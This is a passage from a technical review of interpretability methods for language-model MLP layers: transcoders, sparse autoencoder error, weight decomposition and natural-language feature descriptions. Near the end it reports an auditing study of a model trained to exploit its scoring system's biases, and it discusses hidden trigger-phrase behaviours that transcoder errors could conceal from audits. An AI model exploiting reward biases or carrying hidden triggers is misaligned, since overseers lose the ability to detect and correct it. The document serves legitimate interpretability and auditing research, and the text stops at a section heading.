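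A case study with the Russian word for "red" shows what combining neurons can add. When Gemma 3 4B translates the word, three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them stands for red alone. One also responds to words like "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded most strongly to "red" and matched none of these neurons individually. The decoder vector of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

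0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × (words like "rid") + 0.09 × (the letter R)

The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the decoder vector, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. This is how a transcoder should resolve polysemantic neurons, and the feature corresponds to identifiable parts of the layer. But this is one example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how much the model itself uses such a feature.

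The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also gave better circuit graphs. With 10 to 100 active units per token, more of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt than in graphs of pruned neurons. TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

Most of these results come from dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mainly English text. In a mixture of experts, a layer can have as many neurons as a typical transcoder has features. One such layer in Qwen 3.5 has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 half-neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders of ordinary width on these models, because such a transcoder would have little room for anything except copies of neurons. But when they trained a transcoder on this layer, its features matched only about a quarter of the neurons.

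### Dividing the weights into pieces

The layer's weights offer another way to check what a transcoder finds, and they need not be divided neuron by neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of their 67-million-parameter model into a sum:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece U_c V_cᵀ responds to one input direction, V_c, and writes to one output direction, U_c. A piece can span many neurons, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the matrix minus the sum of the pieces, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the matrix exactly. Training keeps Δ small.

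A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is on each token. Training favours having few necessary pieces per token. It also requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is partly or fully switched off. Some combinations are chosen at random, and an optimiser picks others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces across the whole model, including attention, of which an average of 205 were needed per token.

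Bushnaq and colleagues compared this with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, their pieces increased the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This was also true when they counted active weights, which matters because a piece and a feature are different sizes.

But they had trained the pieces on the model's predictions and the transcoders on the layers' outputs. When they gave both methods the same objective, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although the pieces were still consistent across the three test protocols. The first comparison therefore shows the effect of the training objective at least as much as any benefit of working with weights.

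The stronger argument for dividing the weights concerns feature splitting, in which a wider transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a layer has a mechanism that adds 1 to some output whenever a text mentions an animal. A transcoder could use one feature for cats, one for dogs and one for horses, each adding 1 when active. The output is right as long as only one of these features is active at a time.

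The same split fails with pieces of the weights. Suppose the cat, dog and horse pieces all respond to the direction for animals. On a text about cats, the dog and horse pieces count as unnecessary, but training will sometimes leave them switched on. With all three on, the output is 3 instead of 1, so training discourages the split.

The counts of live units fit this argument. When Bushnaq and colleagues widened their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of live features grew almost in proportion. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from half to four times that of the main decomposition. (These counts use a stricter definition of "in use" than the 10,000 above.) So the number of live features in a transcoder depends mostly on the chosen width and is a poor measure of how many distinct things the layer does.

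However, the pieces do not fully meet the method's own standard. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination of unnecessary pieces produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model. A 160-step search raised it to about 25, at which point the altered model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable. But the search changes only pieces the method has marked as unnecessary, so the model must still depend on combinations of them on some tokens.

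## What the error term contains

Researchers can compute the error term exactly on any token, but the result is a vector without labels. Unlike the transcoder, it has no features that they can compare with neurons.

The name "dark matter" comes from astronomy, where it stands for mass that astronomers infer from its gravity but cannot see. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use it for the part of a model's activations that SAEs leave unexplained. They assume that an activation x is a sum of features plus something dense:

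x = Σ_i w_i y_i + Dense(x)

Here y_i is the direction of feature i and w_i is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. Dense(x) could be noise in every direction, or any other structure that a few fixed directions can't capture. An SAE learns the most common features, with slightly wrong strengths ŵ_i and directions ŷ_i. Its error then has three parts:

- **missing features:** the sum of w_i y_i over the features that the SAE has not learned
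- **dense structure:** Dense(x)
- **introduced error:** the sum of (w_i y_i − ŵ_i ŷ_i) over the features that it has learned

A wider SAE should miss fewer features, but extra width may do little to reduce the other two parts of the error. The same three parts may also make up a transcoder's error, but nearly all the direct evidence comes from SAEs on the residual stream, and some inferences that hold for an SAE fail for a transcoder.

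### The floor in SAE scaling laws

The first sign that width might not be enough came from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations. They fitted the error with the formula

error = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the width and k is the number of active features. The first term shrinks towards zero as the SAE gets wider. The second, B(k), is a floor that doesn't depend on width.

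With the fitted constants and 128 active features, doubling the width cuts the width-dependent part of the error by about 14%. The rest of the error is a floor that added width does not reduce, at about 0.18 in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Going from 32,768 features to 16.8 million lowers the predicted FVU from 0.39 to 0.23, so most of the error at the larger width is the floor. Allowing more active features lowers the floor slowly, from about 0.20 with 32 active features to about 0.18 with 128.

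Gao and colleagues had not been sure that the error would have a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, and that widening an SAE reduces the error from this noise extremely slowly. For example, if the noise has 100 dimensions with equal spread in each, and the SAE may use one feature per token, halving the squared error would take roughly 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as many features. On a graph of error against width, such a slow decline would look flat.

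The fitted floor describes what SAEs of realistic width achieve with Gao and colleagues' training method, not a strict mathematical limit. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature, much as a wide enough transcoder could memorise its training text.

The floor and the slope also seem to depend on the layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published SAEs. It treated a layer's activations as points on a curved surface, and measured how sharply the surface curves and its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the surface. These properties predicted how fast the error falls with width, including some variation that a layer's depth could not reliably explain.

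Training SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension controlled how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, and curvature controlled how much error was left at the largest width. Covering a curved surface with flat patches gives some intuition for this. The gap between a patch and the surface grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch, so halving the width of every patch cuts the gap to a quarter. But on a ten-dimensional surface, this takes about 2^10, or 1,024, times as many patches.

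The evidence for actual floors in Gemma is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. At the few layers with three or more widths, the fitted floors were in the order predicted from the geometry.

### Splitting an SAE's error in two

Engels and colleagues looked at the error vector itself. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found the linear map that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation x:

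x − SAE(x) = (Bx + c) + r(x)

They call Bx + c the linear error and the remainder r(x) the nonlinear error. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. It explained less for wider SAEs and for those with more active features.

Some of the error's linear predictability follows from its definition, because an SAE's error is a part of its input x. Let F be the SAE's FVU, and suppose x has mean zero and the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, as training on squared error tends to ensure. Then predicting the error as F times x explains a share F of the error's variance. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.3, at least 30% of its error's variance is linearly predictable, whatever the error contains. This probably also explains some of the decline in predictability with width,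 because wider SAEs have a lower FVU.

Shrinkage, the tendency of some SAEs to make every activation too small, can't be the whole explanation. If the fitted map merely rescaled x, its predictions would point along x, with a cosine similarity of 1. Engels and colleagues checked this to rule out shrinkage and found a similarity of around 0.5.

#### What each part seems to contain

In one middle layer of each Gemma model, widening the SAEs with L0 held fixed shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Since wider SAEs learn more features, Engels and colleagues conclude that the missing features must be in the linear part. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers had few SAEs to compare.

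They then extrapolated the curves to much larger widths. The total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain however wide the SAE became. They attribute this remaining linear error to dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly to error the SAE itself introduces. This interpretation depends on both trends continuing well past the largest SAE in the data.

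Nobody knows the true features, so Engels and colleagues checked the method on artificial activations. They took one SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and fed them back into the same SAE. They could then remove features to imitate missing ones, add noise to the input to imitate dense structure, or add noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error.

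The method failed on activations built from random vectors. Real activations are presumably more like an SAE's reconstructions than like sums of random vectors, but they also contain what a reconstruction leaves out, which is the part in dispute. The explanations of what the linear and nonlinear parts of the error contain are still hypotheses, although the split itself is measured.

#### Tests on the two parts

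If the linear error contains more missing features than the nonlinear error, a second SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this with a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, training a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The features from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability.

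Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on the linear part left more than half of the variance unexplained, which is a poor result if that part is mostly ordinary features that a wider dictionary would capture. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part explained 41% of it, much more than expected if that part contained no such features.

A weak encoder could be one source of introduced error. An SAE picks its active features with a single linear map and a threshold, which may often pick the wrong ones. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for a good combination of the same decoder vectors, with the same number active. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so bad choices by the encoder don't seem to cause much of it. The decoder vectors may be slightly wrong, or the nonlinear error may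 contain more dense structure than the labels suggest.

SAEs on the components that feed into the layer (the previous attention output, the previous MLP output and the earlier residual stream) each explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help someone tracing a circuit, because it connects some of the error to named features earlier in the model, though most of the error stays unexplained.

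### Tokens that stay hard at every width

The average error may not show whether a wider SAE fixes the tokens that a narrower one reconstructed badly or improves every token slightly, leaving the worst ones still the worst.

Engels and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active features. They predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a constant. The predictions were good, though less so for pairs that were further apart in width. When they split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear error shrank with width and the nonlinear error changed little.

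A somewhat wider SAE therefore probably won't do much to reduce a large error on an important token. This matters more for explaining a single answer than for the average loss, because a large error on one token can invalidate a circuit.

A linear function of the activation x also predicts which tokens will have large errors. In the main comparison, it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, although it did noticeably worse in the first and last few layers. Token identity, the length of the activation, the number of active features and the model's loss were much weaker predictors, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

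A simple example shows how a linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose x is the sum of two features along perpendicular unit vectors y₁ and y₂, each either off or on, with strengths 3 and 4 when on. The squared length of x is 9 if only the first is on, 16 if only the second is, and 25 if both are. If a = 3y₁ + 4y₂, the dot product a · x is also 9, 16 and 25 in these cases. The match is exact only for on/off features at right angles, but it suggests why a sum of sparse features should have a predictable length.

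Engels and colleagues also found that, across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the linear error was notably easier to predict than that of the nonlinear error. They take this as evidence that the nonlinear error is not just a sparse sum of features in x.

None of these tests used a transcoder. Transcoders may well have persistently hard tokens too, for example where the layer combines an unusual number of features. But an SAE and a transcoder won't necessarily fail on the same tokens, because an activation can be hard to reconstruct even if the MLP layer computes something simple from it, and the reverse is also possible.

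### Whether SAE errors do more harm than random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more. Zaher and colleagues describe the difference as several-fold, with variation between layers. If SAE errors were mostly noise, the two changes should have had about the same effect.

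The comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. If the direction is chosen without regard to this variation, most of it may lie along directions that later layers hardly respond to.

Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that purely random directions had much less effect than directions based on artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. He moved each activation x towards another activation x′ by adding a multiple of x′ − x. This creates its own problem because subtracting x removes some of what the model was using. Heimersheim later noted that he had become less confident in his result that directions towards real activations matter more than those towards artificial ones.

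Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided the problem by taking their baseline directions from the difference between two activations unrelated to the token. They tested pairs of real activations and pairs of artificial ones with matching covariance, on about 2 million tokens of web text. Both baselines generally produced KL divergences much closer to those of SAE errors than purely random directions did. In the middle of GPT-2 small, SAE errors and the artificial baseline had nearly the same effect.

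Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers and could not explain it, so Engels and colleagues put it too strongly when they summarise this work by saying that the effect disappears. In a forum version of the Lee and Heimersheim paper, Daniel Lee (2024) leaves open whether the variation comes from the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers.

The errors still do substantial harm, because the better baseline changes only what Gurnee's measurements are compared with. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real features, some added and some removed. An SAE error that matches this baseline therefore does about as much harm as adding and removing real features at random.

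To measure the harm from each part of the error, Engels and colleagues inserted an SAE into the middle of Gemma 2 9B and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects predictions, but the experiment doesn't show why adding it back helps. It may carry information about the text, or it may only return the activation to the range that later layers normally receive.

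An error's length is also a poor guide to its harm because the relationship between the two depends on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors of ordinary SAEs and found that the model's predictions barely changed at first, then changed steadily more. When the SAEs had been trained on the model's predictions, the errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, then did damage very quickly. (Two unrelated activations in that layer are about 82 apart.) This kind of training seems to move the error into directions that affect the predictions little, up to a point. Training a transcoder on KL divergence might do the same, which would make its error look harmless in a substitution test without making it any smaller.

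A researcher could repeat the baseline experiment for a transcoder by taking the difference between the layer's outputs on two unrelated tokens, rescaling it to the length of e(x), and subtracting it from the layer's output. Purely random directions would again be too easy a comparison.

### What changes for a transcoder

A limited search found no published work that splits transcoder error into linear and nonlinear parts. Fitting a linear map to the error would be easy, since it needs only the recorded inputs and outputs, but the map would be harder to interpret because a transcoder's target is MLP(x) rather than x.

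Some of an SAE's error is bound to be linearly predictable from its input x, because the error is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A transcoder's error is the part of MLP(x) that it fails to reconstruct, so the definition doesn't guarantee that a linear map from x can predict any of it. If a linear map did predict half of a transcoder's error, the result would be due to the layer and the transcoder, not to how the error is defined.

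The error need not come from missing features. Suppose the layer, among other things, slightly shrinks every vector x in the residual stream by adding −0.1x. A sparse transcoder can only approximate this, because the shrinking applies to all directions at once. The leftover error would be linear in x, but the dictionary would not be missing any concept that a wider transcoder could add.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a transcoder's missing features may not appear in the linear part at all. In an SAE, a missing feature's contribution is already there in x, and a linear map can read it off if other features don't overlap with it too much. In a transcoder, the missing contribution is

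ReLU(enc · x − b) dec

which is zero until enc · x exceeds the threshold b. Suppose enc · x follows a bell curve across tokens, as it might if many unrelated features each contribute a little to it. If the feature is active on half of all tokens, a linear map can predict about 73% of the variance in its contribution. If it is active only above two standard deviations, which is about 2.3% of tokens, the share falls to about 9%.

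If enc · x is instead zero except when the concept is present, the contribution is proportional to enc · x, and the prediction is perfect. Real features probably fall between these cases. But many transcoder features are active on far fewer than 2.3% of tokens, so much of what a wider transcoder could still learn may be in the nonlinear error. Someone who applied the SAE labels unchanged would call this introduced error and wrongly conclude that more width was useless.

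Training transcoders of several widths at the same L0 would help to identify the source of the nonlinear error. If the error fell with width, missing features would be the likely reason. If it stayed constant, as it did in some SAEs, the rank limit and faulty features would become better explanations.

### A skip connection as absorbed error

A linearly predictable error is easy to remove from a transcoder. Suppose a researcher has trained a plain transcoder and fits the matrix A and vector c that minimise

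E‖e(x) − Ax − c‖²

If a linear map Ax + c predicts part of the transcoder's error, researchers can use TC(x) + Ax + c as the replacement. This is a skip transcoder, with A as its skip matrix. The features and L0 stay the same, but the FVU falls from F to at most F(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the error's variance that the map explains. For example, if the FVU is 0.20 and the map explains half of the error's variance, the new FVU is at most 0.10.

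The figure is lower only because half of the old error term is now called Ax + c. Nobody understands that half any better than before.

Skip transcoders normally learn the matrix and the features together. When training on squared error has converged, no small change to W_skip or to the output bias can lower the average error, and this requires

E[e(x) xᵀ] = 0 and E[e(x)] = 0

The remaining error is uncorrelated with every entry of x, so on text like the training text it has no linear part. The method of Engels and colleagues would therefore label all of it nonlinear, but that result would follow from the architecture and wouldn't show how much of the error comes from missing features. On different text, some linear error could return, because the best matrix for web pages may not be the best one for code.

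Learning both together also lets the matrix take over work that features were doing, as Paulo and colleagues suggest. W_skip x may therefore hold some of the old error and some of what a plain transcoder had explained with features. Comparing FVU figures gives a rough idea of how much the two overlap. These numbers are made up:

| Replacement | FVU |
|---|---|
| Linear map alone | 0.60 |
| Plain transcoder | 0.18 |
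| Skip transcoder | 0.10 |

Compared with the plain transcoder, the skip connection seems to account for only 0.08 of the variance, but a linear map alone accounts for 0.40. The features account for between 0.50 and 0.82, depending on whether the variance that either could explain is credited to them or to the linear map. Readers can't determine this range from a paper that reports only the last row.

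The skip connection adds nothing to L0 partly because L0 counts only sparse features. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, as a feature does, but these pieces have no threshold and are active on every token. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a full-rank W_skip contains 3,584 of them, compared with the few dozen sparse features active on a given token. If a few pieces accounted for most of the skip connection's output, a researcher could try to interpret each one and count it in L0 as always active.

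Engels and colleagues suggest a related design for SAEs that adds a low-rank dense channel alongside the sparse features. The low rank keeps the channel from copying the input. Copying wouldn't help a transcoder, because a transcoder has to predict the MLP layer's output from its input.

The loss figures suggest that a transcoder's linear error can affect the model's predictions. In the Pythia-160M comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the skip connection removed about 40% of the loss increase. Most of the increase remained, as did any error that a single matrix cannot absorb. That error includes missing features with thresholds. It also includes the layer's dense responses that change from token to token, which the transcoder cannot reproduce because of the rank limit.

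The error term also includes error caused by training failures. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on an artificially sparse layer, a 1% error remained, even though zero error was possible.

The encoder test that Engels and colleagues ran on SAEs could separate some of these causes in a real layer. A researcher would search for the combination of k decoder vectors that best matches MLP(x), then compare it with the combination the transcoder used. Whatever error remains with the best combination comes from the decoder vectors or the limit on k, and the rest comes from the encoder. The encoder may well cause more of the error in a transcoder than in an SAE, because a transcoder's encoder never receives the vector that the transcoder has to match.

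## Whether the error term rules out a full explanation of the layer

Bushnaq and colleagues require a full explanation of a network to be an algorithm that someone could follow from input to output and that is essentially equivalent to the network's own. For a single MLP layer, this means a readable account from which a person could predict the layer's output on any input without running the layer.

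It is easy to explain the layer if the explanation only has to predict the output or only has to be readable. The layer's weights predict its output perfectly, but nobody can read them. Anyone can understand a sentence such as "this layer recalls facts about people", but it predicts almost nothing about the output.

The prediction need not be exact. If A(x) is the output that an account predicts, it would be enough that

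‖MLP(x) − A(x)‖ ≤ ε for every input x

where ε is so small that later layers respond in the same way. But the condition covers every input, whereas published error figures are averages over text.

The equation MLP(x) = TC(x) + e(x) meets this condition with ε = 0, but as an explanation it is circular, because computing e(x) requires running the layer it is meant to explain.

### Where a transcoder account falls short

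The error term is one of four gaps between a transcoder and a full explanation:

- **Error term:** no feature accounts for e(x).
- **Skip connection:** in a skip transcoder, nobody has a readable description of W_skip.
- **Descriptions:** a label such as "Polish surnames" only roughly indicates when a feature is active and how strongly.
- **Mechanism:** the transcoder may compute the right output in the wrong way, and so go wrong on unusual inputs.

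FVU measures only the error term. Suppose a researcher predicts the layer's output from the written descriptions of the features, and call this prediction T(x). Its total error is

MLP(x) − T(x) = e(x) + (TC(x) − T(x))

The part in brackets can be large even if the transcoder is perfect.

### Replacing the encoder with written descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested the descriptions directly. They trained a skip transcoder on the MLP layer in the sixth block of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. They then replaced its encoder with a language model that had only the descriptions to go on:

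1. A language model looked at texts on which a feature was active and wrote one sentence about what they had in common.
2. Llama 3 8B Instruct received this sentence and a new passage, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the passage's last token fitted it.
3. The researchers averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave to each. If Llama gave 90% to 0 and 10% to 5, the result was 0.5.
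4. They rescaled these results so that each feature's predicted activations had the same distribution as its real ones.
5. They kept the 32 largest predictions, multiplied them by the features' decoder vectors, and used the sum in place of the features' normal output.

The decoder vectors remained lists of numbers, so this tested descriptions of when features are active, but not of what they do to the output. Even this took about 327 million ratings for 10,000 prompts, because every prompt needed a rating for every feature.

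Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting losses with those of Pythia-160M at earlier points in its training. The comparison is rough because the loss on these prompts did not fall steadily during training.

| Version of the model | Share of training with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its normal encoder | 25% |
| All activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% |
| Layer's output set to zero | about the same as with descriptions |
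| Descriptions, without the rescaling step | almost none |

The descriptions preserved almost none of what the layer contributes to prediction. Predicting that every feature was inactive, without using the descriptions, would have done only slightly worse. Replacing a random selection of features, instead of those with the best descriptions, gave a higher loss than zeroing. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

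#### Too many false alarms

Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity, the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly identifies as inactive. On any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms:

| Specificity | Features wrongly predicted to be active |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 |
| 99% | about 330 |
| 99.9% | about 33 |

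The measured specificity was around 80%, which means about 200 false positives for every feature that was really active. The rescaling step removed most of them, but it also set many correct predictions to zero.

Feature descriptions can therefore do well in an ordinary test and still be useless for prediction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries shared between several layers or models. It reports an average specificity of at least 88% in a test where a language model judged 25 tokens for each feature. In Paulo and Belrose's transcoder, a specificity of 88% would mean that about 3,900 features per token are wrongly predicted to be active.

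A one-sentence description may also be too short to capture what a feature does. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a skip-transcoder feature that activates most strongly on computer code and more weakly on all sorts of text. The description "active on code" would fit the strong activations well but miss most of the weaker ones.

#### How far to trust the result

The problem could be Llama rather than the descriptions. A related experiment by EleutherAI, on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, gives some evidence against this. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the share of active features identified from 42% to only 44%. Telling the smaller model how accurate each description had been in earlier tests helped more, raising the share to 57% or 58%. Both models date from 2024, though, and a current one might do much better.

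The exact tie between the descriptions and zeroing is less certain, because Paulo and Belrose had only 10,000 predictions per feature for working out the rescaling. When they rescaled to match the true activations on the test prompts, the descriptions beat zeroing. That information wouldn't be available in a fair test, but they expect a larger sample to give the same result without it.

In another respect, the test was generous, because the rescaling used measurements of each feature in the real transcoder, and the descriptions contain none of those numbers. It is also unclear whether the baseline kept the skip connection, because Paulo and Belrose describe the baseline both as zeroing the MLP layer's output and as zeroing part of the transcoder. If W_skip stayed in place, the rewritten model benefited from a matrix that nobody had described.

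### Later attempts

For SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.43 between the true activations and those predicted from the standard descriptions, which corresponds to about 18% of the variance (0.43²). Language models trained to write descriptions could beat this correlation.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of how some of the older feature descriptions were wrong. One feature had a label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit the label did not activate it at all. A new description named the Dart programming language and particular objects in its code, and texts written to fit that description activated the feature strongly. Poor labelling therefore explains some of the gap. Nobody seems to have repeated Paulo and Belrose's substitution with the newer descriptions, so how much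 they would help is unknown.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations directly in text, without using features. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a few lines of text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original activation and the reconstruction. The text preserved 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but it often contained false details, such as the name of a king when the passage was only about his dynasty.

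In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good match shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still be wrong about what the activation does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

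The closest attempt to describe a computation is Hao's informal post *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*. Hao trained a similar pair of models on the total change that all 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B make to the residual stream. The descriptions preserved 50% of the variance, and Qwen's most probable next token stayed the same in 29.5% of cases.

Hao also checked 100 descriptions for whether the predicted next token was plausible and whether the claims about which tokens became more or less likely were correct. The predicted token was plausible in 48 descriptions, the claims were correct in 48, and both were true of 20. If the two were unrelated, both would be true of about 23, so descriptions with a plausible predicted token were no more likely than the others to make correct claims.

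Both methods have a more basic limitation as explanations of a layer. The model that writes the text is given the vector it has to describe, whereas in Paulo and Belrose's experiment Llama had to predict activations from the passage. A description written from the layer's output doesn't let anyone work out that output from the input, even if it preserves 100% of the variance.

### Four positions on the error term

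#### The error will shrink with scale and better training

Olah is the most clearly optimistic about training and sees promising approaches, such as Jacobian matching, although he worries more about mechanism than about the size of the error. Paulo and Belrose are similarly hopeful about feature descriptions, and suggest writing them by contrasting very similar features.

Some of the error is certainly avoidable. The transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a sparse layer kept an error of 1% when zero was possible, and skip connections and MOLTs both lowered the error on real layers. But the error of SAEs seems to approach a floor as they get wider, which suggests that some of the error may be unavoidable.

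A lower error may also matter less than it seems. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, adding extra terms to pruned neurons lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. Each feature added to a transcoder also needs a description and can produce false alarms. At 99.9% specificity, a transcoder with a million features would have about 1,000 false alarms per token instead of 33. Widening the transcoder can therefore reduce the error term while making the descriptions less useful for prediction.

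#### Part of the computation is not sparse

SAE error levels off above zero as SAEs get wider, and Engels and colleagues take this as a warning that wider SAEs may never capture some parts of a model's activations. For a transcoder, this would mean that some of what the layer does isn't a sum of a few on-or-off contributions.

The evidence for this comes mostly from SAEs, and a persistent error could also come from training that fails to find a sparse solution. However, the benefit of skip connections is consistent with the idea.

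But a dense computation can still have a short explanation. If a layer shrinks every vector by a tenth, that fact describes the layer completely, yet no sparse transcoder can copy it. Engels and colleagues also mention earlier findings of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Suppose a model placed the months of the year around a circle and a layer moved each one forward by a twelfth of a turn. We can explain this in one sentence, but a transcoder might need a separate feature for every month.

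If this position is right, the error term rules out a full explanation made only of sparse features, but a different kind of explanation might still succeed. In the worst case, the dense part has no pattern. Then no description of it would be much shorter than the weights, and the best hope would be that later layers don't use it.

#### The replacement has the wrong form

Bushnaq and colleagues object to replacing the layer at all. A transcoder is wider than the layer and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the layer can't. Researchers have to guess what form the layer's computation takes, and if they guess wrong, the transcoder may learn a different structure. Dividing the weights into pieces avoids this guess, because any combination of pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have.

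It also lets researchers make edits to the network that a replacement does not. In a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece, which changed which emoticons the model predicted.

Although the pieces add up to the weights exactly, so that this method seems to have no error term, a short explanation of one token includes only the pieces needed for that token. It leaves out thousands of others, and switching off the wrong combination of those can ruin the model's predictions. The omitted pieces correspond to e(x) in a transcoder.

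Pruned neurons have exactly the same form as the layer, but they still had a higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than transcoders. Choosing the wrong form may well cause some of a transcoder's error, but leaving things out to keep an explanation short causes error whatever form the explanation takes.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to have met their own standard either. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given text, but nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph. To make that possible, they would also need to explain how the pieces interact at each neuron's nonlinearity, which they have only begun to study.

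#### A partial account is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues also partly accept this fourth position. They think a short description that omits barely active pieces is mostly faithful, and usually worth having because it fails only in extremely rare cases.

A transcoder circuit can be useful without being complete or accurate in every detail, as long as researchers can check the leads it gives them by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the text from their autoencoder in this way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the text suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

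The same work shows how a partial account can fail. Researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and automated agents had to discover this. An SAE did not reliably help the agents. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents found none for the general idea that linked them. The SAE was trained on generic text, without the documents that had taught the model this idea.

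A partial explanation of the layer is enough if it covers the part someone needs. The average error doesn't show whether it does.

### Rare inputs and absent behaviours

The error term matters most to people who want to show that a model will never do something. Suppose they worry about a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase, and they examine every feature in the transcoder and find none related to it. They still couldn't conclude that the layer plays no part in the behaviour, because the part of the layer's output that the transcoder leaves unexplained might contribute to it.

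Say that one token in a million completes the trigger phrase. On ordinary tokens, the transcoder's squared error is 10% of the variance of the layer's output. On the trigger, the transcoder misses everything important, and the squared error is 100% of the variance. Then

FVU = 0.999999 × 0.10 + 0.000001 × 1.00 = 0.1000009

Even if the error on the trigger were a hundred times larger, the FVU would be only 0.1001, and nobody would notice the difference from 0.10.

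An error of size T on a share p of tokens adds at most pT to the average. The average alone can rule out such an error only if it is below pT, which in this example is 0.000001. The FVU of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders with 32 active features was about 0.2, which is 200,000 times that threshold.

Even this assumes that the test text contains the trigger as often as other text does. If one token in 100 million completes the trigger phrase, a test on 3.2 million tokens, the number Dunefsky and colleagues used, has about a 97% chance of not including it. And someone who knows the phrase can type it whenever they like, so its frequency in ordinary text doesn't limit how often it will do harm.

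A transcoder is also most likely to lack features for rare inputs. Training lowers the average error, and a feature for a rare input hardly changes that average. The SAE that missed the general idea behind the scoring biases may be an example.

Researchers can show that a behaviour is present by finding a feature and confirming its effect in the real model, but failing to find one doesn't rule the behaviour out. Šekrst and Geld raise this concern about natural language autoencoders, where a regulator might take the lack of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

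#### Measuring the error on each prompt

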